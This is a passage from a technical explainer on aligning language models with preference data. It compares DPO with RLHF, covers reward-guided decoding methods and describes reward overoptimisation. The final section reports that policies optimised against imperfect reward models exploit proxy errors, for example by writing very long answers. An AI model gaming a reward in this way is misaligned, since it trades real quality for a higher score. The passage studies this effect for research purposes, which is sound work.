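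r(w) − r(l) = β · log[ p(w) / π₀(w) ] − β · log[ p(l) / π₀(l) ].

Now put the policy being trained, π, in place of p, and call the right-hand side the margin, m. The Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β · log[ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β · log[ π(l) / π₀(l) ].

The quantity β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the policy's *implicit reward* for a text. It is positive if training has made the text more likely and negative if less likely.

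The numbers from the first section confirm the algebra. At β = 1, steering raised the probability of "You should tell her" from 0.30 to 0.38 and that of the longer reply from 0.10 to 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.23 and 1.23. They differ by 1.0, the true gap between the two rewards.

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so every margin m is zero and every loss is 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, with a weight of 1/(1 + exp(m)). The weight is 0.88 when the implicit reward favours the rejected text by 2, and 0.12 when it favours the preferred text by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or outperformed PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, for models of up to 6 billion parameters.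 DPO is also much simpler to run because it needs no sampling during training.

### How a preferred text can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is a difference, so the loss can fall even when the preferred text becomes less likely. Suppose training changes the log-probability of the preferred text by −1 and that of the rejected text by −3. At β = 1 the margin is −1 − (−3) = 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The preferred text is now only 37 per cent as likely as before, and the rejected text 5 per cent as likely.

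If each text started with a probability of 0.10, the two now have probabilities of 0.037 and 0.005. The 0.158 they lost has gone to texts outside the pair. Perhaps nobody has compared those other texts with anything, and the loss for this pair is the same whether they are excellent or terrible.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reviews several earlier studies of this effect, including experiments by Fahim Tajwar and co-authors and analyses of single training steps by Arka Pal, Noam Razin and others. A fall in the probability of both texts in a pair is not always a fault. In the reward-tilted distribution too, any text with a reward below β · log Z loses probability, so both texts should become less likely if the model usually writes something better than either. But DPO learns only from the fixed pairs and has no reward model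 to score the texts that gain probability, so whether those texts are good depends on how the network generalises.

A related problem arises when each pair has only one judgment, because a larger margin then always lowers the loss and the best margin is infinite. β sets how fast the implicit reward grows as the policy moves, but it cannot stop the movement. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Adam Fisch and co-authors in which this tendency often produces policies that give even preferred texts almost no probability. An explicit reward model can overfit in the same way, but the second stage of training still penalizes the policy for moving away from the base model.

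### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. They prove that for any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, there is a policy whose implicit rewards match it, apart from a constant for each prompt. That policy can be any assignment of probabilities to texts, but a real network has a fixed number of weights and can produce only some of those assignments, so it may be unable to match a given reward.

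Gopalan and colleagues built a small example to show what can go wrong. It has three possible texts, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the base model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probabilities of texts 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. A positive θ makes text 1 more likely and text 2 less likely, and a negative θ does the reverse. Text 2 has the highest reward, so θ should be negative.

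Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between texts 1 and 3. Text 1's reward is higher by 1, so readers prefer it 73 per cent of the time. To match this rate, DPO needs a margin of 1 between the two texts. In this policy that margin equals β · θ, so DPO sets θ to 1/β, which is positive. This makes text 1 more likely, in line with the comparisons, but it also makes text 2 less likely. Too few comparisons involve text 2 to counteract this.

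Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards weights each of the three texts by how often the policy writes it. At the starting point, raising θ shifts probability from text 2 (reward 3) to text 1 (reward 2), which lowers the expected reward. The optimiser therefore lowers θ to about −1/(2β). The results for β = 10 are as follows.

| | True reward | Base model | Unrestricted optimum | RLHF, one parameter | DPO, one parameter |
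|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Text 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Text 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 2.07 | 2.02 | 1.97 |

DPO has made the best text the least likely and left the model worse than before training, even with unlimited, accurate data and a perfectly minimised loss. If most comparisons had been between texts 1 and 2 instead, DPO would have set θ to −1/(2β), in agreement with RLHF. The outcome therefore depends on which pairs people compare, even when all their judgments come from the same rewards.

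The comparison somewhat favors RLHF, because it assumes the reward model has learned all three rewards correctly. A real reward model trained on very few preference comparisons involving text 2 might get that text's reward wrong. Gopalan and colleagues derived their general results for large β, where the policy stays close to the base model. The example's model has one parameter, while a language model has billions, though still far fewer than there are possible texts. The example therefore proves that the failure can occur, but doesn't show how often it does.

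Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each text's implicit reward and allows only offsets that would not change the RLHF solution. In the example, texts 1 and 2 must have the same offset. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0, which have the same gaps as the true rewards. The policy can therefore fit the comparisons and still move in the right direction. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on the question set MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. Training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself narrowed the difference, with 46.6 per cent for DPO and 52.0 per cent for AuxDPO. These gains fit the theory but do not prove that misspecification held DPO back.

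An explicit reward model can be misspecified too if its network cannot represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds theoretically that the gap between RLHF and DPO depends on the kind of misspecification and on how efficiently each method uses its data. Its experiments used only small models.

### When the base model favours the rejected text

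Yang and colleagues propose a different condition. They claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred text in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires that the base model not favour the rejected text too strongly. In symbols, the condition is

log[ π₀(w) / π₀(l) ] > −[ r(w) − r(l) ] / β.

Suppose the base model gives the preferred text a probability of 0.01 and the rejected text 0.50, with a reward gap of 1.0 and β = 0.5. The left-hand side is −3.9 and the right-hand side is −2, so the condition fails. Optimal steering multiplies the ratio of the preferred text's probability to the rejected text's by e², or about 7.4. This reduces the rejected text from 50 times as likely as the preferred text to about 7 times as likely.

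Yang and colleagues are right that this can happen, but it does not make the two methods differ, so the "only if" half of the theorem does not hold. For example, when the reward gap is 1.0, the better text is preferred 73 per cent of the time. The average DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 1.0, which gives exactly the ratio that RLHF reaches. Their proof that the methods diverge constructs a new policy that gives the preferred text a higher probability, and calculates that its loss is lower. But the calculation counts only judgments in favour of that text and leaves out the 27 per cent that go the other way. It also never uses the assumption that the condition is violated, so the same steps would seem to prove that the methods diverge even when the condition holds.

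Their example does show a limit that the two methods share. The DPO loss can fall to its minimum while the model still writes the rejected text more often than the preferred one, because training rewards improvement relative to the base model. Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, constrained preference optimisation, which adds a margin to push the model towards making the preferred text more likely than the rejected one. On Llama 3 8B it won 32.6 per cent of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9 per cent for DPO, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, it won 26.6 per cent against 25.1 per cent. These modest gains come from a different training target, and it is not obvious that this target is always better. A particular careful 200-word answer can be far less likely than a curt refusal even in a model that nearly always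 answers carefully, because there are so many ways to word a careful answer.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, make another criticism that applies beyond DPO. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a DPO-type loss improves a base model on prompts it handles badly, it must make the model worse on prompts where it already behaves ideally. Suppose readers prefer one of two replies 73 per cent of the time and the base model already writes that reply equally often. If ideal behaviour means matching readers' preferences in proportion, training should change nothing. But DPO with β = 1 adds 1.0 to the reply's log-odds, raising its share to 88 per cent. The reward-tilted distribution does the same, so RLHF has no advantage here. Whether 88 per cent is worse depends on whether the model ought to reproduce the spread of people's preferences or favour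 what most of them prefer.

The original claim holds only as an equivalence under ideal conditions. The two methods reach the same policy if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data contain enough judgments linking all the relevant texts, the networks can represent both the reward and the ideal policy, and training finds the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The most serious practical difference is probably that DPO, in its original form, never scores the texts the model writes as it changes during training.

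### Fresh samples and current practice

*DeepSeekMath* directly tests how much fresh samples matter by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on correct answers to mathematics problems, written either by the initial model or by the current one. The results were similar early in training, when the two sets of answers were nearly the same. Later, training on the current model's answers did clearly better on both benchmarks. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting fresh human comparisons during training helped with summaries but made little difference on two style tasks. When labellers compared the results with those from training on comparisons collected beforehand, they split 50 to 50 on positive sentiment and 52 to 48 on vivid description.

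Developers now use both families of methods. DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics and, as Lambert notes, has since used it in other work. The two 2026 studies described above, one on mathematics and code and the other on medical rubrics, also used it. Gopalan and colleagues write that both companies and open-source developers have adopted DPO because it takes little compute. These published cases may not match what the largest closed laboratories run today. The choice depends partly on the available data, since GRPO needs a reward that can score thousands of new texts during training, while DPO can start from comparisons people have already made.

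## Steering the output without retraining the model

PPO, GRPO and DPO all change the model's weights, so each new reward requires another training run. *Reward-guided decoding* leaves the weights unchanged and applies the reward while the model generates text. This suits rewards that differ from user to user, and the simplest version works even when the weights are secret. However, it requires extra computation for every text.

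### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N* sampling draws N complete texts from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. To see how far this moves the output from the base model, lay all possible texts along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, and give each a segment as long as its base probability. Drawing a text from the base model then amounts to picking a random point on the line, and best-of-N keeps the rightmost of N points. That point has density N·u^(N−1) at position u, so its KL divergence from a single random point is

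∫ N·u^(N−1) · log( N·u^(N−1) ) du = log N − (N−1)/N.

Points in the same segment stand for the same text, and merging them can only lower the divergence. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N, and it is nearly exact when no single text has much probability. It gives 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 4.55 nats for N = 256. The average position of the rightmost point is N/(N+1), so the chosen text can outscore a fresh sample from the base model at most that often, which is 94 per cent of the time for N = 16.

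The reward-tilted distribution has the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at its KL divergence. The example of the neighbour's plants shows how close best-of-N comes to that maximum. The last column uses β ≈ 0.76, which gives a divergence of 0.52 nats, the same as best-of-4.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Reward-tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These things happen." | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
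| "You should tell her." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| "You should tell her and replace any that died." | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.26 |

Best-of-4 falls slightly short because it uses only the order of the rewards. Its column would be the same whether the third reply had a reward of 1.01 or 100. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Joy Qiping Yang and colleagues that best-of-N optimises the penalised objective asymptotically, but at finite N its distribution can differ a good deal from the optimal one.

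Best-of-N and the reward-tilted distribution differ most on rare texts. Best-of-N can return only a text it has drawn, so it makes no text more than N times as likely as before. The sermon from the first section, with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, has a probability of at most 16 in a million under best-of-16, but 98 per cent under the reward-tilted distribution at β = 0.5. A moderate N therefore offers some protection against rare texts with mistaken scores, though this protection weakens as N grows, as the next section explains.

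The procedure requires N generations and N reward evaluations. They can run in parallel, but most of the computation goes into texts that the program discards, including some that were going badly from the first sentence.

### Adding the reward token by token

A program can avoid completing low-reward texts by checking the reward at every token. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses these methods, including ARGS, which Maxim Khanov and co-authors published the same year.

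1. Take the k tokens that the base model considers most likely to come next. Rashid and colleagues use k = 10.
2. Append each candidate to the text so far and compute the reward r of the result.
3. Give each candidate the score log π₀(token | prompt, text so far) + r/β.
4. Convert the k scores to probabilities with a softmax and draw one token, or simply take the token with the highest score.
5. Append that token and return to step 1 until the text ends.

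The result resembles the reward-tilted distribution, but its normalising sum is easy to compute because it covers ten tokens instead of every possible text.

### Scores for unfinished text

Step 2 is a problem because it requires a reward model to score an unfinished text, and most reward models are trained on comparisons between complete texts. The Bradley–Terry loss then has no term for an unfinished text, so the model can give it any score without changing the loss. Rashid and colleagues prove this and give the extreme example of a reward model that scores every complete text correctly and every unfinished one zero. This model has a perfect training loss, but when the loop uses it, all ten candidates get the same reward at every step until the last, and the program writes as if there were no guidance.

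In practice, a reward model trained on complete texts will usually generalise to some extent to unfinished ones. When Rashid and colleagues used ARGS to steer GPT-2 Large in summarising Reddit posts, the average reward rose from −0.11 to 1.57, so the reward model's scores for unfinished summaries carried some information. Training the reward model on unfinished texts as well raised the average to 2.36. ARGS did worse in tests by Kanai and colleagues, where it scored below the best of 1,024 samples in all twelve combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, often by a wide margin.

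### The exact value of an unfinished text

There is a correct score for an unfinished text, and it follows from the reward-tilted distribution. That distribution gives each complete text a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). To find the probability that the next token is v, add these terms over every complete text that begins with the text so far, s, followed by v. The result is proportional to the base probability of v multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might continue. So the score that belongs in step 3 is V/β, where

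V(s) = β · log E[ exp(r/β) ],

with the average E taken over the base model's continuations of s. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, present this formula as the solution of the penalised objective when the reward arrives only at the end.

In the example, a reply begins with "These" (base probability 0.60) or "You" (0.40). After "You", the base model writes the reply with reward 1 three times in four and the reply with reward 2 once in four. At β = 1 the average of exp(r) after "You" is 0.75 · 2.72 + 0.25 · 7.39 = 3.89, and V is its logarithm, 1.36. "These" leads only to a reward of 0, so its average is exp(0) = 1 and its V is 0. Multiplying 0.40 by 3.89 and 0.60 by 1 and rescaling gives "You" a probability of 0.72. The reward-tilted distribution gave the two replies beginning with "You" the same total, 0.38 + 0.34. Using the exact values at every token reproduces that distribution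 without searching over complete texts.

Computing these values is hard because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. A program can sample some continuations and average, but a few rare ones may account for most of the average. With the sermon included and β = 0.5, the true average of exp(r/β) at the start of the reply is about 493. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss the sermon and give an estimate of about 8. The program would also have to repeat the sampling for every candidate token at every position, so most methods train a network to predict the value instead.

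### Ways of estimating the value

Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on prefixes. When people preferred one text to another, they treat the first i tokens of the preferred text as better than the first i tokens of the other, for each length i. Given enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how often people prefer texts that start with the first prefix to texts that start with the second. The resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two tilted distributions, one for prefixes of length i and one for length i − 1. These probabilities do not combine into the tilted distribution over complete texts, which Rashid and colleagues accept so that the method runs in reasonable time.

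*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, gives a case where prefix training goes wrong. Suppose the best text was preferred to one rival, and that rival was preferred to two poor texts that open the same way as the best one. The shared opening then has one win and two losses against the rival's opening, so the trained model steers away from it. An opening's score depends on which continuations appear in the data and how often.

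Controlled decoding, a 2024 method by Sidharth Mudgal and co-authors, has the base model complete many prefixes and trains a network to predict the average reward of each prefix's completions. Rashid and colleagues also object to this method. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, while another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the method avoids the only prefix that can reach 6. They argue that a prefix's value should equal the reward of its best continuation, regardless of the base model. They train a network so that each prefix's value matches the highest value among its one-token extensions. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than the prefixes of the best text.

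Scoring a prefix by its best continuation is right for finding the single best text but wrong for the penalised objective, whose exact value depends on the base model. At β = 1, the risky opening has the higher exact value, about 5.3 against 4 for the safe one. At β = 10, the safe opening is higher, at 4 against 1.7, because steering this weak would not stop the base model from finishing the risky opening badly. In general, V approaches the average reward as β grows and the best reward as β shrinks to zero. For the prefix "You" at β = 1, the average reward is 1.25, the exact value is 1.36 and the best reward is 2. Scoring with these values gives "You" probabilities of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.83 respectively. Scoring by the best continuation therefore steers harder than β implies, and it gives a prefix full credit for a continuation that the base model would almost never write.

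Bobbili and colleagues train a small network on judgments of whether a sampled continuation is better than the one the base model produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. This removes the need for a separate reward model. The exact formula still requires an average of exponentials, which they approximate by predicting the average preference.

A network's prediction errors carry over into the token probabilities, whatever quantity it predicts. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward of 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one, so the average reward of a prefix is the probability q that the finished text is safe. Many methods multiply a token's base probability by exp(q/β). At β = 0.1, overestimating q by 0.1 makes the token too likely relative to the others by a factor of e, about 2.7. Part of this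 sensitivity arises because exp(q/β) is an approximation. For a reward of 0 or 1, the exact multiplier is 1 + q · (exp(1/β) − 1), which increases by only about 12 per cent when q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 at β = 0.1. The exact formula is more sensitive to errors when q is close to zero.

Einbinder and colleagues instead propose a filter that removes every token whose estimated q is below a chosen threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. An error in the estimate therefore matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. They also bound the share of safe texts that the filter would disturb. If the base model answers safely 95 per cent of the time on every prompt and c = 0.3, the bound is (0.3/0.7) · (0.05/0.95), or about 2.3 per cent. The bound assumes exact values of q, so with estimated values they set the threshold using a separate sample of safe texts.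 The filter suits a minimum standard better than a quality to be maximised, because it does not favour higher values of q above the threshold.

### Carrying many drafts forward

*Sequential Monte Carlo* combines features of best-of-N and token-by-token guidance. The program keeps a set of unfinished drafts, extends each by a block of tokens, and multiplies each draft's weight by a factor that depends on its reward so far. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, the program resamples, drawing a new set in proportion to the weights. If four drafts have weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the new set of four will contain, on average, half a copy of each of the first two, one copy of the third and two of the fourth. The program therefore devotes more computation to promising drafts before they are complete.

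These weights have the weakness described above, since a draft's reward so far may be a poor guide to how it will end. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a lookahead term, the expected reward factor over the rest of the text. If the reward arrives only at the end, this term equals exp(V/β), where V is the exact prefix value. The method estimates the term from two sampled continuations, and to save computation it does so only for low-reward drafts that resampling has duplicated. For each of these drafts, it generates an alternative last block, estimates the lookahead term for both versions, and accepts or rejects the change by a standard rule (Metropolis–Hastings) that leaves the target distribution unchanged.

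They tested the method with 16 drafts on three models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 |
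|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 41.5 | 36.2 |
| Low temperature | 52.4 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 69.0 | 42.7 | 36.6 |
| Best-of-N | 60.9 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 68.4 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 78.7 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 62.8 | 51.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, lookahead | 87.8 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 56.1 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 78.5 | 52.4 | 49.2 |

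The HumanEval gains over most of these baselines are less impressive than they look. The reward for programs came from running unit tests, and unit tests also decide the final score. The GRPO baseline was trained on mathematics, not programming. In a separate comparison at equal token budgets, best-of-N ranked programs by their probability under the model, without using the tests. Some of the improvement also comes from low temperature, which the new method uses too and which makes the most likely tokens even more likely at each step.

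The fairest comparison is between the two versions of sequential Monte Carlo, because they used the same reward. Adding lookahead raised scores by 9 to 15 percentage points on HumanEval and 3 to 9 on MATH500. Lookahead takes more computation, but extra computation alone did not produce the same gain. On 82 of the HumanEval tasks, the version without lookahead stopped improving at 73 per cent, while the version with it reached 94 per cent at about 144,000 tokens per problem. On mathematics, the setting most favourable to the GRPO-trained model, sequential Monte Carlo with lookahead scored clearly higher than GRPO on two models and 0.3 points lower on the third.

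### Steering the hidden state

The last layer of a language model converts a list of numbers, the hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A program can steer the text by adding a vector to this hidden state at each position, without changing the model itself. AISP, a method by Kanai and colleagues, finds suitable vectors by trial. It draws several sets of random vectors, with one vector for each position, then generates a text with each set and computes its reward. It then averages the sets, giving more weight to those that produced high rewards, and centres the next round of random vectors on that average.

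With 32 rounds of 32 texts, AISP had a higher average reward than the best of 1,024 ordinary samples (best-of-N) in all twelve settings. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers. With Llama 3 8B on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the reward rose from −2.38 to −1.39, and GPT-4 preferred AISP's answer 51 per cent of the time and best-of-N's 42 per cent. With the same model and reward on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred each method's answer 41 per cent of the time.

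*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of steering cannot reach every reward-tilted distribution. The exact method adds V/β to the score of each candidate token, and these additions can form any pattern across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. A steering vector typically has a few thousand numbers, which the last layer turns into token scores in a fixed way, so it cannot produce most of those patterns. The vector for the fifth token is also the same whatever the first four tokens were. The program may need to raise the score of "and" after "You should tell her", but "and" may lead to a worse continuation after a different opening.

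Large steering vectors can also distort the text. Entesari and colleagues therefore penalise a vector by how much it changes the token probabilities. The penalty is half the variance of the vector's changes to the token scores, with each token weighted by its probability under the base model. For small vectors, this approximates the KL divergence between the steered and base models' next-token distributions. A vector that raises every score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it receives no penalty. Their method, MISVO, had the highest average reward in five of seven settings, tied with best-of-N in one and scored below AISP in one.

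They also measured how far the steering moved a model of 1.2 billion parameters, on 100 prompts with 256 generated texts each.

| Method | Reward of best text found | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | at most 4.55, by the formula |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

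The measured figures sum the divergence at each token along texts written by the base model, so they are not strictly comparable with the best-of-N bound. The gap is still very large, with MISVO showing roughly ten times the divergence for a gain of 0.7 points of reward. The same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so it is unclear how much of that gain a reader would notice. MISVO also took 49 seconds per prompt, compared with 24 for best-of-256, and used nearly three times the memory.

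### Comparisons with trained models

Rashid and colleagues compared reward and generation time directly in their 2025 paper, using Llama 3.2 1B to summarise 100 Reddit posts.

| Method | Weights | Average reward | Time for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | unchanged | 0.98 | 2 min |
| Controlled decoding (average reward) | unchanged | 1.15 | 29 min |
| ARGS (reward model for complete texts) | unchanged | 1.46 | 32 min |
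| Reward model trained on prefixes | unchanged | 1.56 | 31 min |
| Scoring by the best continuation | unchanged | 2.05 | 5 min |
| PPO | trained | 2.05 | 2 min |
| DPO | trained | 2.08 | 2 min |

The standard errors are 0.14 to 0.19, so the best decoding method and the two trained models score about the same. The decoding method is faster than older ones because its network scores every possible next token in one call, while the older methods make ten. It needed about 53 reward calls per summary, compared with about 600 for the older methods. The order was again unclear on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where the decoding method scored 1.80, DPO 1.73 and PPO 1.92.

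Best-of-N is competitive when the extra computation is acceptable. In the 2024 experiments by Rashid and colleagues, best-of-10 scored 2.2 on summaries, against 2.41 for PPO and 0.81 for DPO. On dialogue with Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.17, against −0.79 for DPO and −0.88 for guidance with prefix training. GPT-4 also favoured DPO over prefix-trained guidance on the dialogue task, choosing the guided answer in 27 per cent of comparisons and rating 14 per cent as ties. On a third dataset, however, guidance won 65 per cent of comparisons with DPO. A poorly tuned DPO run could account for some of these differences.

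Best-of-10 always adds nine times the base model's computation. For token-by-token guidance, the overhead depends on the size of the reward model. Scoring ten candidates per token added 4.3 times the base computation for GPT-2 Large, but 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, whose reward model was about twenty times smaller than the language model. A small reward model may be less accurate, and the weaker results on dialogue came from the Llama 2 setup.

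Two methods can earn the same reward at different KL divergences from the base model, since a trained model can gain reward by moving further away. Best-of-10 stays within 1.40 nats of the base model. Training has a clear advantage when the steering must be strong. Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment policy at 10 nats, and best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per continuation to reach that divergence, while their trained policy needed one.

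Guidance can be even slower in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in any order. The usual method fills one blank at a time and reruns both the language model and a reward model after each one. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found that the program can reuse the reward model's guidance for several blanks, as long as it updates the language model's predictions after each one. This made generation up to 4.4 times faster with similar rewards.

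For ordinary models, the choice between decoding and training depends largely on how many texts one reward will steer. In the summary experiment, the fastest decoding method took about 1.8 seconds longer per summary than a trained model. Ten hours of training on the same hardware would therefore save time overall only after about 20,000 summaries. A reward used for one user or one afternoon will rarely steer that many texts.

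## What happens when an imperfect reward is pushed hard

Training and decoding both raise the reward as far as they can, whether or not it is accurate. The *proxy reward* is the number a program maximises, and the *true reward* is the quality its designers want. *Overoptimisation* means raising the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

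### How selection favours errors

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A text can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and for the top scorers both are usually true. Out of 16 texts, the one with the highest proxy score is on average about 2.5 above the mean on the proxy but only 1.25 above the mean in true reward, because half of the apparent gain is error.

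In general, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(true)/[Var(true) + Var(error)]. This share is constant, so errors of this kind exaggerate progress but never reverse it. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to become less reliable at high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers are consistently better in the reward model's training data, the model learns to give credit for length. The optimiser then produces answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. The paper reports that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

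### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring this effect with human judges would take many judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then maximised each proxy's reward by best-of-N or PPO and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

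Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold reward, R, closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline started later. The second curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

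For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve is d(1 − 0.2d). It peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed (N) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these constants, going from 147 samples to 22,000 gains nothing. Losing the whole improvement would take an impractically large number of samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and that form then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

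Reinforcement learning can move the model much further. Its curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in reward, so a divergence that is too large for one method may be harmless for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

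A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The curves measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not mistakes in people's judgments or any biases in the gold model, including biases about values. Real quality could therefore start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

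### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of texts are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most

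σ · √( 2 · min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the gain grows with √K, which matches the early part of the best-of-N curve. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other text, so a program can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 log n).

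The formula implies that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. It also implies strongly diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

This model predicts that the true reward levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall. The results differ because the proxy in the constructed optimum equals the average true reward given the data, so it remains right on average however strongly a program optimizes for it. A trained network is not guaranteed to be right on average when it scores unfamiliar texts.

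To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two fits were nearly indistinguishable. √M explained only 80.3 per cent. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels were free of noise. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so M could grow only by adding prompts, and some of the benefit may come from the greater variety of prompts. The tests used best-of-N and reweighted samples, without human labels or policy training.

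### When rare errors are very large

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the base model on average, so a policy can still behave normally almost always and very strangely on rare occasions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a policy can make the penalty ineffective when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

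The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto texts that score above t, which adds about c or more to the expected proxy reward. If the base model gives those texts a total probability of q, the resulting KL divergence from the base model is about (c/t) · log[(c/t)/q]. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, with a light one, q = exp(−t).

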